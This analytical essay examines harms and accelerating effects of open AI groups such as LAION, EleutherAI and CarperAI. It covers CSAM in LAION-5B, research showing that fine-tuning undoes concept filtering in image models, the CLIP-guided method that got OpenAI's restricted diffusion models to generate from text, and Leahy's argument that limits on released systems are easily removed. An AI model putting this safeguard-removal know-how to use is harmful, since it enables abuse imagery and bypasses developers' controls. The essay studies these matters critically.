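The abuse images in LAION-5B were probably the least important cause of models' ability to generate such images. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two without having seen any abuse. Thiel thought the illegal images "likely" had some influence on the output but did not claim it was drastic. Measuring that influence would require an otherwise identical model trained without them.

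It mattered more that the developers of the early Stable Diffusion models trained them on both pictures of children and explicit pictures of adults. They could have left out most of the explicit pictures, because LAION had labelled them. Stability AI says it used a filtered part of the dataset, but it did not tell The Register whether that part contained CSAM. The company also stresses that its partner Runway released version 1.5, the one Thiel criticised most, and that Stability AI disagreed with that decision. This is a weak defence, because Stability AI had published the very similar version 1.4 two months earlier.

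Stability AI then filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0. Many users were unhappy with 2.0 and kept using 1.5. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre said of the older model, "We can't take that back." Thorn reported in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) that altered versions of 1.5 were still the most popular tool for making CSAM in dark-web communities of abusers two years after its release.

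These are versions that users fine-tuned on pornography and, in some cases, abuse images. Fine-tuning can add what the original training data lacked, so better filtering by LAION or Stability AI might not have prevented them. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), using a picture of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They trained image models with and without pictures of children and asked people to judge the results.

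The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset with billions of images. To measure how much protection the filter gave, Creţu and colleagues calculated how many attempts a user would need. If a model produces the unwanted picture with probability r each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

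1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r = 25%, for example, the chance of at least one success passes 95% on the eleventh attempt. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance, although the children they generated looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the protection that filtering provided.

They also tested what would happen if a filter were perfect. They chose a Pokémon character introduced in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have learned it. No prompt they tried made the model draw the character. After fine-tuning, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

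Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The filtering also made some innocent subjects, such as playgrounds, harder to generate. The models tested were much smaller than commercial ones, but the researchers expect stronger models to be easier to misuse. Filtering text about dangerous biology held up better in EleutherAI's tests, perhaps because an attacker needs specialised documents to undo it, whereas ordinary photographs are easy to find.

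So publishing the model's weights did more to enable this harm than the 1,008 images in LAION-5B. LAION still contributed by supplying data for a capable open model. But it spent so little on the dataset that a company able to train Stable Diffusion could have paid for a similar one. Without LAION, the model would probably have come somewhat later.

### Misuse since the dataset's withdrawal

Removing LAION-5B from the web did not affect models people had already downloaded. Thiel knew of at least five incidents in the months before the interview in which someone appeared to have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. By 2026, according to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

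*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied altered models that imitate real people, mostly adults. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. One user had uploaded 975 of these models, and together they had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people imitated weren't celebrities in any ordinary sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of 2,083 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

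People can use these models for harmless pictures too. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy". The tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave users a reason not to advertise them. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues never ran the models.

Their study also shows how quickly offenders can move to a new model. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, a higher-quality open image model. Within about five months, users had downloaded Flux versions made to imitate real people from Civitai 721,705 times, close to the 759,049 lifetime downloads of comparable Stable Diffusion versions. Among the altered models Hawkins and colleagues examined, 29% of those based on Flux imitated a real person, compared with 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion. Even if every copy of Stable Diffusion had disappeared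 by then, much of this activity could have continued with Flux.

The IWF has continued to find more AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2025 it identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that showed realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos belonged to the most severe category in British law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

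AI-generated material still appears in only a small share of reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing it in 2025, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery that year, so about one in 635 involved realistic AI-generated material. However, a single report can contain many pictures.

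These figures don't show how much of the material came from models trained on LAION's data, because the IWF counts what its analysts find and doesn't break the totals down by model. The largest increase in 2025 was in video, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't produce on its own, so newer tools probably account for much of the recent growth. Some of the victims are known to be current schoolchildren. In the first half of 2026, under-18s in Britain made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). These reports include pictures edited without AI.

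Governments have begun to act against the altered models themselves. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill to criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse. Such a law punishes the person who fine-tunes a model for this purpose, not the group that published the dataset or the original weights.

### Books3 and the Common Pile

EleutherAI's Pile raised a different problem, copyright. About an eighth of it was Books3, the text of some 197,000 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, had compiled Books3 from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated ebooks. He wanted to give the public something like the book collections OpenAI had used for GPT-3. EleutherAI named Bibliotik as the source in its paper on the Pile, and Meta listed Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA model.

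In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, but other people already had copies. Authors sued several companies, including Meta, for training models on their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence that the training damaged the market for their books, but he said that such training would be illegal in many cases. That same week, another judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but not keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, but its later $1.5 billion settlement covered books from two other pirate libraries.

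In June 2025, EleutherAI announced a legal alternative, the Common Pile. It contains eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse, from 30 sources such as scientific papers, government documents and computer code. EleutherAI and its partners tested it by training two 7-billion-parameter models, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, but less well on tests of everyday common sense.

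This is good evidence that developers could have built the open models of 2023 without pirated books. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models of 2025, which companies trained on many times more text. The volunteers also took several years to produce a replacement, whereas Books3 had immediately provided them with a large collection of books.

### Did openness cause the harm or expose it?

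Thiel acknowledges that he could study LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. He suspects that other image models have the same problem to varying degrees, but their developers keep the data secret. A company could have trained on the same pictures without outsiders finding out. Fortune (2023) notes that Thiel scanned only LAION's dataset in this study, so the results can't show that it was worse than others.

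Releasing the dataset openly also spread the images, because everyone who downloaded the pictures in LAION-5B made another set of copies, while a company that collects them privately makes only its own. Scrutiny came more slowly than advocates of open data expect. LAION-5B was available for more than a year before Thiel examined it, and he needed access to PhotoDNA and help from organisations that may legally handle abuse images. Most people who could download the dataset had no lawful way to check it for CSAM.

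A developer could check its private data without publishing it, by comparing it with a child-protection organisation's fingerprints or letting an independent auditor do so. Thiel would prefer to open the data behind closed models to public audit. Either approach would be better than secrecy, which leaves outsiders to rely on a company's own account of what it trained on.

Books3 is a clearer case of openness exposing something closed companies also did, which was to train on copyrighted books. Authors could find out that their books had been used because EleutherAI and Meta had named the collection. Documenting the data seems to have made these groups easier to sue, and Stella Biderman has argued that the resulting lawsuits made companies more secretive without much changing what they train on.

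The release of model weights was the decisive kind of openness for new abuse images. People run Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their own machines, where no company can block a prompt or inspect a picture. Although LAION replaced its dataset eight months after Thiel's study, offenders still have copies of Stable Diffusion that nobody has been able to replace.

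## Did the groups speed up AI, and did they draw people into safety work?

Many critics of the open groups worried less about misuse than about the groups speeding up AI. In their view, work that speeds up AI is harmful even if no criminal ever uses it, because AI may become very powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Defenders reply that the leading companies didn't need help from volunteers, and that the groups' open servers drew people into safety research.

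A release can help the leading developers reach a new ability sooner or help everyone else catch up. Catching up can also affect the pace of AI development. Rethink Priorities argues that the number of serious contenders and the leader's margin over them affect how competitive development is, and therefore how fast it goes.

### What the leading companies gained

The order of events is strong evidence that EleutherAI did not set off the race to build large language models. DeepMind had built a language model better than GPT-3 before EleutherAI released the Pile or any model of its own. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalled that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

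In the nine cases that Rethink Priorities studied, published code and similar materials mostly helped organisations such as Meta and EleutherAI, which were not leading developers of language models. EleutherAI saved about a month on GPT-NeoX-20B by copying the training settings in the GPT-3 paper, but the work took about two months longer than it would have if ready-made open code had existed. Two of EleutherAI's main software tools came from Nvidia and Microsoft.

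The Pile probably saved some companies work, but not much money. Rethink Priorities estimates that the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000 to produce and that the computing for such a project typically costs 31 times as much, so a company that could afford the computing could also afford the text. Rethink Priorities still advises developers not to publish large new datasets, because each published component makes the next project a little easier.

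EleutherAI also came across an important discovery without recognising it. GPT-NeoX-20B was still improving after training on the whole Pile, about 300 billion tokens, so the team kept going to 400 billion. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. A few months later, in 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been training their models on too little text. Rethink Priorities estimates that applying this result cuts the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. EleutherAI had left its training log public, without announcing it, to see who would notice. As far as the group knows, the first to notice was an anonymous 4chan user. There is no sign that this clue to the Chinchilla result helped a competitor.

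Rethink Priorities did most of this research between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and studied only language models. It warns that many of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

EleutherAI probably had more effect on smaller developers, but they didn't depend on it for long, because larger free models overtook GPT-NeoX-20B before the end of 2022. The project also let CoreWeave, which was just starting its cloud computing business, test its hardware and learn what training a large model requires. The volunteers spent two weeks setting up the new machines by trial and error. CoreWeave then helped launch a paid service that ran the finished model for customers. Another early customer could probably have taught CoreWeave the same things, perhaps a little later.

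### A picture generator in six days

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from image generation. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI released several diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. OpenAI had trained them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI wrote in its documentation that it was willing to release the models only because they couldn't generate anything outside ImageNet's categories.

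Six days later an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings got them to do so. The method, CLIP-guided diffusion, combined one of the new models with CLIP, which OpenAI had already published:

1. The diffusion model starts with noise and removes a little of it.
2. CLIP scores how well the unfinished picture matches a text description.
3. The program calculates which small change to the picture would raise the score, and makes it.
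4. The process repeats until the noise is gone.

Neither model alone could turn text into pictures. OpenAI had presumably tested the diffusion models without considering what people could combine them with, although it never explained how it assessed them. A developer who releases a model in effect also releases every combination of it with models people already have.

EleutherAI concedes that its pictures were clearly worse than those from DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI had kept private. But its method avoided tens or hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time, and people could run it in a web browser through Google Colab. VQGAN-CLIP, an earlier method from the group, had done something similar that spring. By early 2022 the field was moving so fast that three models, each better than the last, appeared in a single week.

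EleutherAI's members contributed to that pace, and most of those with image generation experience then went to work for Stability AI. Others were also making progress, and OpenAI had shown with DALL-E that text-to-image generation worked. Still, a few volunteers made widely available an ability that a leading company had tried to withhold, which EleutherAI never managed with language models. It is hard to say how much sooner good open image generators arrived as a result. Some months seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has studied the question as Rethink Priorities studied GPT-3.

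### Tools for training on human feedback

CarperAI's work is harder to classify. After finishing an EleutherAI project on learning from people's preferences, Louis Castricato noticed that nobody was building an open equivalent of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. CarperAI wanted every academic and commercial laboratory to be able to use the method. Within about eight months it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers.

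Safety researchers need tools like trlX, CarperAI's main library, to test, for example, whether training on human feedback teaches a model to flatter people. But a company can use the same code to turn a raw language model into a product. OpenAI had already published the method, so trlX saved people engineering work without revealing a secret. It would have helped small companies and universities most, since OpenAI had its own code. CarperAI's tools probably did little to speed up the leaders, but they may have helped others catch up. A list of the papers and products that used trlX would be better evidence of its effect than the nature of the method, which can be used to argue either side.

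### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2022

Open groups could also speed up the leading companies by frightening them. Some evidence of this came out in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an email on 1 October 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware "before Stability or someone else does" (Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

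Other messages from that year show the same concern. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a text from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who worried that the company was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wanted to get its technology to as many people as possible, partly to keep the company's lead. But she objected to rushing something out within weeks in response to a rumour that Stability AI was about to release a similar model.

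So an open competitor influenced what OpenAI's leaders discussed. But that competitor, Stability AI, was a company, and the volunteers were involved only indirectly, through LAION's data and the people Stability AI had hired from EleutherAI. Altman's proposal would also have spread an ability OpenAI had had since 2020 rather than created a new one. If it had worked as he intended, other developers would have released fewer open models.

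OpenAI didn't carry out the plan at the time, and its next open-weight language model was gpt-oss, in August 2025. Fortune (2025), reporting on the announcement that April, names the Chinese company DeepSeek as the apparent trigger, but also says business customers wanted the flexibility of open models. None of the published messages links Stability AI to the timing of ChatGPT or GPT-4. Such a link would be much stronger evidence of acceleration.

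### Who publishes the leading open models now

Volunteers no longer supply the strongest open models, most of which now come from Chinese companies. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked models from Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek as the top three. They scored between 52 and 54 on its index of general ability, while the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60. Hugging Face's survey that autumn found that most of the popular open models on its site were Chinese. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), reports that people had built more than 170,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen alone, and that on some tests the best open models trailed the closed ones by two to five months.

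Developers use these models heavily. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens it processed in one week of November, or about 53%. The Chinese total may include some closed models.

Chinese companies would very probably still be publishing strong models today if EleutherAI had never existed, because companies and governments have their own reasons for openness. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes openness as part of a broader political message from China's leaders, and quotes Xi Jinping's call in 2026 for "open source, collaboration and sharing". EleutherAI may still have made open release respectable, and the companies may have followed its example.

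### Where EleutherAI's members went

Leahy said in 2022 that five core members had changed jobs directly because of EleutherAI, and that four of them had gone into alignment. He didn't name them, but the group's history fits the claim reasonably well. Of the members who left for Conjecture and OpenAI in 2022, Leahy, Black and Gao went to work on alignment, and Wang went to work on language models.

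The claim covers only people who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, so it leaves out core members who stayed where they were or moved for other reasons. It also doesn't establish that EleutherAI drew people into safety work. Leahy was talking to alignment researchers before the group existed. In 2019 he tried to reproduce GPT-2, and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, persuaded him not to release the result. Gao already had an alignment research agenda when he left for OpenAI. EleutherAI may have done more to give these people skills and reputations than to change their minds.

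Leahy said that most of his knowledge came from building models and studying them closely, and that this experience was essential for setting up Conjecture. In late 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, offered to help EleutherAI and asked Leahy whether he had thought of starting a company. By early 2023 Conjecture had 18 full-time staff and had run the first round of an incubator for alignment researchers.

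Leahy also wanted to reach ordinary machine learning researchers, who often thought of alignment as an eccentric interest of a few people in Berkeley. At EleutherAI they could meet people who took alignment seriously and had also trained large models. The group ran an alignment course adapted from one by the researcher Richard Ngo, and a reading group to which it invited researchers who had written interpretability papers. Leahy said he knew several professors who came because of the interest in scaling and left thinking that alignment might be important. He did not name them, and their change of view does not show that they went on to work on alignment.

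Many others went into other work. Phang and colleagues say that people joined at first because they wanted an open model as capable as GPT-3, for research and so that its dangers would not stay hidden. EleutherAI's 2022 retrospective ends with comments from eight members or teams about what the group had meant to them. Three mentioned alignment, but none of them said EleutherAI had introduced them to it. Another comment came from Wes Brown, who found the group while looking for software to write stories. He went on to work on CoreWeave's machines for GPT-NeoX-20B and made a career in machine learning infrastructure. The sample is small and EleutherAI chose whom to ask, but it could have found better examples if it had wanted to show that it led people into safety careers.

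The same training can prepare people to do safety work or to speed up AI. Rethink Priorities found that, after computing power, the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was a shortage of people who knew how. It estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. EleutherAI gave hobbyists that experience for free, and some of them went on to work at companies that build more powerful models. This was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's concerns when it refused to support the group.

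So many of EleutherAI's alignment researchers left to continue that work at Conjecture and OpenAI that for part of 2022 the group was "not in a good position" to do alignment research outside interpretability.

### The 2025 summer programme

The group now has a more organised way to bring people in. In August 2025 it held its first Summer of Open AI Research, for the newcomers who kept arriving with no research experience and no obvious way to start. With no budget, the organisers collected 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the safety organisation Apart and elsewhere. They expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks.

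EleutherAI accepted 142 people. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 people (70%) were still active at the end. Some participants carried on for months afterwards, which led to at least four papers at conference workshops. Most of the people involved had never published before.

| Paper | Subject | Is it about safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Traditional Approach to Symbolic Piano Continuation* | Continuing a piece of piano music | No |
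| *Attention-Guided Audio Compression for Multimodal LLM* | Compressing sound for a language model | No |
| *Persona-Vector Routing* | An interpretable guardrail against false statements by a language model | Yes, in a broad sense |
| *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* | A weakness in how models understand space in pictures | Not directly |

One of the four papers is about safety, but only if safety includes making chatbots more reliable. Two of the 27 authors wrote it. The spatial paper identifies a flaw in existing models, but correcting that flaw would mainly make them more capable.

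The programme did more than its published papers show. Its projects included mechanistic interpretability and AI safety, and more papers were under review when EleutherAI wrote its account. One participant, a physicist by background, went straight on to a fellowship at MATS, which trains alignment researchers, and thought the summer had made the difference to how his application looked. This is the effect EleutherAI's defenders have in mind. Nobody has published how many of the 99 followed a similar path, and outsiders would have learned more from a short questionnaire a year later than they can from the testimonials. On the published evidence, the programme trains AI researchers in general, a few of whom go into safety.

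### One attempt at a total

The person who interviewed Leahy in 2022 tried to add up these effects, giving each of eight effects a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value. The unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as much harm as that paper did, and +1 means enough good to cancel that harm.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
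| Making researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Models it might release later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Releases and scaling together** | **−1.9** | **−0.025** |
| Making machine learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in present-day AI methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
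| Creating a community where the two groups could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Community and careers together** | **0.9** | **3.3** |
| **Total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

The interviewer concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". All of the estimated benefit comes from the group's effect on people, because the four effects of releases and scaling add up to slightly less than zero even at their most favourable. The estimate therefore does not support the view that the releases themselves were good for alignment, although it predates Pythia and the research that followed.

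The total is not really an 80% range, as the interviewer admitted. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above. If the eight effects are independent, the chance that all of them fall below their ranges at once is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. High values usually offset some of the low ones, so the range for a total should be narrower than the sum of the separate ranges. For independent, bell-shaped errors, the rule is to square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root:

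√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The midpoints of the eight ranges add up to about 1.14, so the 80% range would be 1.14 ± 0.84, or roughly 0.3 to 2.0. The interviewer's wider range would contain the true value about 99.9% of the time. Adding the endpoints gives an 80% range only if all eight values rise and fall together. That is unlikely here, because if EleutherAI was more influential than the interviewer thought, its benefits and harms were probably both larger, which would push the total in opposite directions.

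This correction favors EleutherAI by making the whole range of the estimate positive. But it treats the effects as separate, and the four benefits overlap heavily. Machine learning researchers heard about alignment through the community, and alignment researchers learned about large models there. The community also helped core members build the skills and contacts they used in their new jobs. Counting it as a separate benefit therefore counts some of the good twice. Leaving the community out lowers the midpoint of the total from 1.14 to 0.56. If all four were one benefit, worth no more than the largest of them, the midpoint would be −0.34. The result turns negative once overlap accounts for more than about 54% of the claimed benefit.

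The interviewer also changed Leahy's claim about careers. Leahy said that four of the five core members who changed jobs went into alignment. The interviewer's version was that four of the five core members did, which makes it sound as if EleutherAI sent nearly all of its leaders into alignment.

However, one of the harms now looks overestimated. The interviewer allowed that EleutherAI's later releases might do as much damage as the GPT-3 paper, but the models it trained for Pythia, Deep Ignorance and the Common Pile were all smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B and far behind the leading models of their time. Setting this harm to zero would add 0.55 to the midpoint. The estimate also leaves out the work on image generation, through which the group probably did the most to speed up AI.

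The least certain part of the estimate is how much each person's move into alignment offsets. If the GPT-3 paper's only harm was to bring the discovery forward by the six months that Rethink Priorities estimated, then by the interviewer's figures, each core member who moved into alignment made up for 11 to 46 days of faster AI progress. That could be right for someone who makes an important discovery and far too high for someone who would have gone into alignment anyway.

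## How members' views on openness changed

By the end of 2022, EleutherAI's three founders, Leahy, Black and Gao, all worked for companies that kept most of their models private. People also change jobs for pay, colleagues or better computers, so this doesn't prove the founders had turned against openness. Comparing what each of them said at different times is more useful. Leahy's record is the longest and most disputed.

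### The GPT-2 copy of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it was worried about fake news, spam and false accounts. OpenAI knew that other people could copy the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

Leahy, then a student, tried to make a copy. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on it, and Google gave him free computing. He then announced in a long essay that he would publish the model on 1 July. He thought releasing it might help people learn to deal with misinformation. He asked readers to argue with him and promised to change his plans if they convinced him.

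Three people from OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. He learned that the company had debated its decision more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then changed his mind with an argument that hardly depended on GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers need to be used to waiting when a colleague raises a concern. Few will wait if they lose credit or customers to people who don't. On 13 June Leahy announced in an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model, though he still stood by "most of what I said" about GPT-2.

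He gave up very little by not releasing his copy of GPT-2, because it was worse than even the small version OpenAI had published. When he learned this, he first thought he might as well release it, since it was no longer much of a threat, but he decided against it as a "mostly symbolic" sign of good faith. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November.

Readers on an AI safety forum argued about why Leahy had changed his mind. One thought it was because important people had treated him with respect. Another replied that OpenAI's staff had done the same for an hour without changing his decision. The second reader has the better case, because Leahy went on using Shlegeris's argument about protecting people who ask for a delay. He made the same point in 2022, when he said that nobody at Conjecture should lose social capital for wanting to keep something secret.

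### From GPT-3 to Conjecture

Thirteen months after that essay, Leahy helped start EleutherAI, a group that set out to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI had also kept private. This looks like a reversal. EleutherAI argued that the GPT-3 paper had already given away the secret, but much the same was true of GPT-2, whose design OpenAI had also published. In 2019 Leahy still thought his case for releasing GPT-2 was mostly right, but he set it aside to help establish a habit of caution. In 2020 he gave that habit less weight, and none of the five premises in EleutherAI's post explains why.

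By 2022 he was defending the releases, though without claiming to be certain. He recalled alignment researchers telling him to use GPT-2 and asking him to name three experiments that needed a larger model. He said he could have named three, but the point was to study large models closely without knowing in advance what he would find.

In the same conversation, he said that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake." He was acknowledging that he could be wrong rather than confessing to an error, and he went straight on to defend the release. The evidence he said had persuaded him was David Bau's work, the use of GPT-Neo by safety researchers at Redwood Research, and what he had learned himself.

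Leahy's reasons for leaving EleutherAI were mostly practical. Volunteers wanted to do the enjoyable parts of a project, so nobody fixed the bugs or collected the data. People had little else to do during the pandemic, but once they had jobs and social lives again, they didn't want to spend two hours in the evening hunting for a bug. EleutherAI agrees in its history, and jokes that Leahy wanted an organisation where he could legally make employees put up pictures of geese and stop them from sharing infohazards.

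He wanted employees because of the volunteers' habits, but he had a separate reason for secrecy. He thought someone trying to make a model safer or easier to understand might accidentally make it five times more efficient, and that a company should have time to notice this before publishing. He also believed that even a 30% chance of very powerful AI within five years was enough to act on. Conjecture described its new default as "a bit of change" from EleutherAI.

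### What Leahy has said since 2023

His warnings about open release became much stronger after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview published that June, he predicted that laboratories might soon build "proto-aligned" systems, which do what they are told even when it is harmful. He thought that publishing one would be fatal, for these reasons:

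1. Such a system is safe only if its users stay within strict limits. Leahy imagined a safety manual of 200 pages.
2. The limits are easy to remove, and removing them often makes the system more powerful. For example, a user can run it in a loop, so that it keeps making plans and carrying them out. A program called AutoGPT already did this with GPT-4.
3. Some people would remove the limits on purpose, because they want to hurt others.
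4. Nobody can take the system back once it is on the internet.

A laboratory with such a system would therefore need the kind of security that governments use. Leahy also wanted researchers to stop publishing, so that nobody could work out from their papers how to build one.

Leahy had always said that some models were too dangerous to release, but his view of who might misuse them had changed. In 2022 he pointed to hostile governments, which could build their own models. In 2023 he worried about small groups on Twitter who said they wanted to harm humanity. He didn't think they were clever enough to build a dangerous system, so they would need somebody else to release one. This is the main objection to EleutherAI's argument about well-funded actors, and Leahy had come to accept it, at least for models much stronger than GPT-J.

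Leahy also sounded less hopeful about understanding how models work. In 2022 he said it was "completely wrong" to call neural networks uninterpretable black boxes, because they contain so much structure. In 2023 he called GPT-4 a black box and said that nobody could really explain why it gave a particular answer. Both can be true, since a network may have structure that nobody has learned to interpret. But EleutherAI's best reason for releasing models was that outsiders would learn to interpret them, and that reason is weaker if progress is slow. Leahy, however, argued for secrecy because of the danger, not because he was disappointed with the research.

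Connor Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies politicians in Washington. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he proposed making it a crime to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost everything that matters. He would also regulate the steps towards it, above all AI systems that develop their own successors. ControlAI takes its legal definition from a bill by two US senators, which covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the American government, and Leahy admitted that this is broad. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog towards a cliff, where the only safe choices are to stop or to go very slowly.

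The ban would not cover most AI. Leahy said he doesn't object to AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the structure of proteins. He never mentioned open weights in the interview, and the ban would apply to superintelligence whether a company kept it private or gave it away. His support for the ban therefore doesn't show that he had come to oppose EleutherAI's releases. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarises another conversation, published in August, in which Leahy said that superintelligence would destroy any country that built it.

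In his current argument, Leahy objects that a few companies are deciding everyone's future because they happened to get there first. The open group LAION made a similar complaint in its 2023 petition, but Leahy wants governments to forbid the most dangerous work altogether.

### Did he move between extremes?

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* treated Leahy's changes of position as a reason to doubt his character. When a reader called this unfair, the critics replied that Leahy had gone from running an organisation that did all its research in public to running one with some of the strictest secrecy rules in the field. They said he had done this without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. They concluded that he might change direction again and that, because Conjecture's secrecy policy had no legal force, nobody should rely on it lasting.

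When a writer described Conjecture as a change in Leahy's beliefs, Leahy replied that it was "not a deep shift", because EleutherAI had only ever argued for releasing particular models in particular situations, and had delayed or withheld some of its discoveries. The writer removed the description. Leahy expected EleutherAI to stay behind the leading models after he left, and it has.

The critics were wrong about Leahy's original position on openness. EleutherAI's published argument included a limit, and Leahy had withheld one of his own models before the group existed. The critics may have confused working in public with releasing models. Phang and colleagues described EleutherAI as the only major laboratory that worked mainly in public and hoped that others would become more open too, but a group can hold its discussions in public and still decide not to release a model.

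The critics had a better point about evidence, at least for 2022. The danger of stumbling on a powerful technique was just as real in 2020, when EleutherAI opened its server to everyone. The closest thing to new evidence that Leahy offered was that the group had found two techniques it thought it should keep secret, and he is the only source for that account. By June 2023, however, he could point to GPT-4 and to programs that let it act without a person approving each step, so anyone who became more cautious that spring had plenty of new evidence.

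Leahy's reply is accurate about the principle, which stayed the same from 2019 to 2022. It is less convincing about his actions, because Conjecture reversed the default on openness. It also doesn't account for his later statements. In 2022 he expected to publish most of Conjecture's interpretability research. A year later he was asking everyone to stop publishing, although he mainly meant work that would help people build dangerous systems.

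His critics suggested two explanations for the swings. The kinder one, which has some support, was that he states his views more strongly than he holds them. For example, he told Clearer Thinking that people have "no idea" how neural networks work. When the host questioned this, he agreed it was a bit of an exaggeration and revised it to "basically no idea".

The other explanation was that Leahy says whatever the people around him reward. The critics thought EleutherAI had rewarded him, financially as well as socially, for championing openness. The group paid nobody at the time, though its reputation did help him start a company. In 2019 many, perhaps most, of the people who wrote to him wanted him to release his model. His decision not to release it disappointed them but pleased OpenAI and the alignment researchers. Almost any decision would have pleased somebody, so this explanation is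 very hard to test.

One of his defenders argued, more practically, that people will stop admitting they have changed their minds if critics treat every change as a sign of bad character. This matters for the debate about openness because a group that decides release by release is only useful if its members can say that an earlier decision was wrong.

### People who stayed in favour

Stella Biderman agreed with Leahy that EleutherAI couldn't keep relying on unpaid work, but she reached a different conclusion. Several companies that build language models offered her jobs in 2022, but she didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI, so she reorganised the group instead. Her decision shows that the problems with volunteer work didn't force anyone to give up on openness, although she needed outside money to continue.

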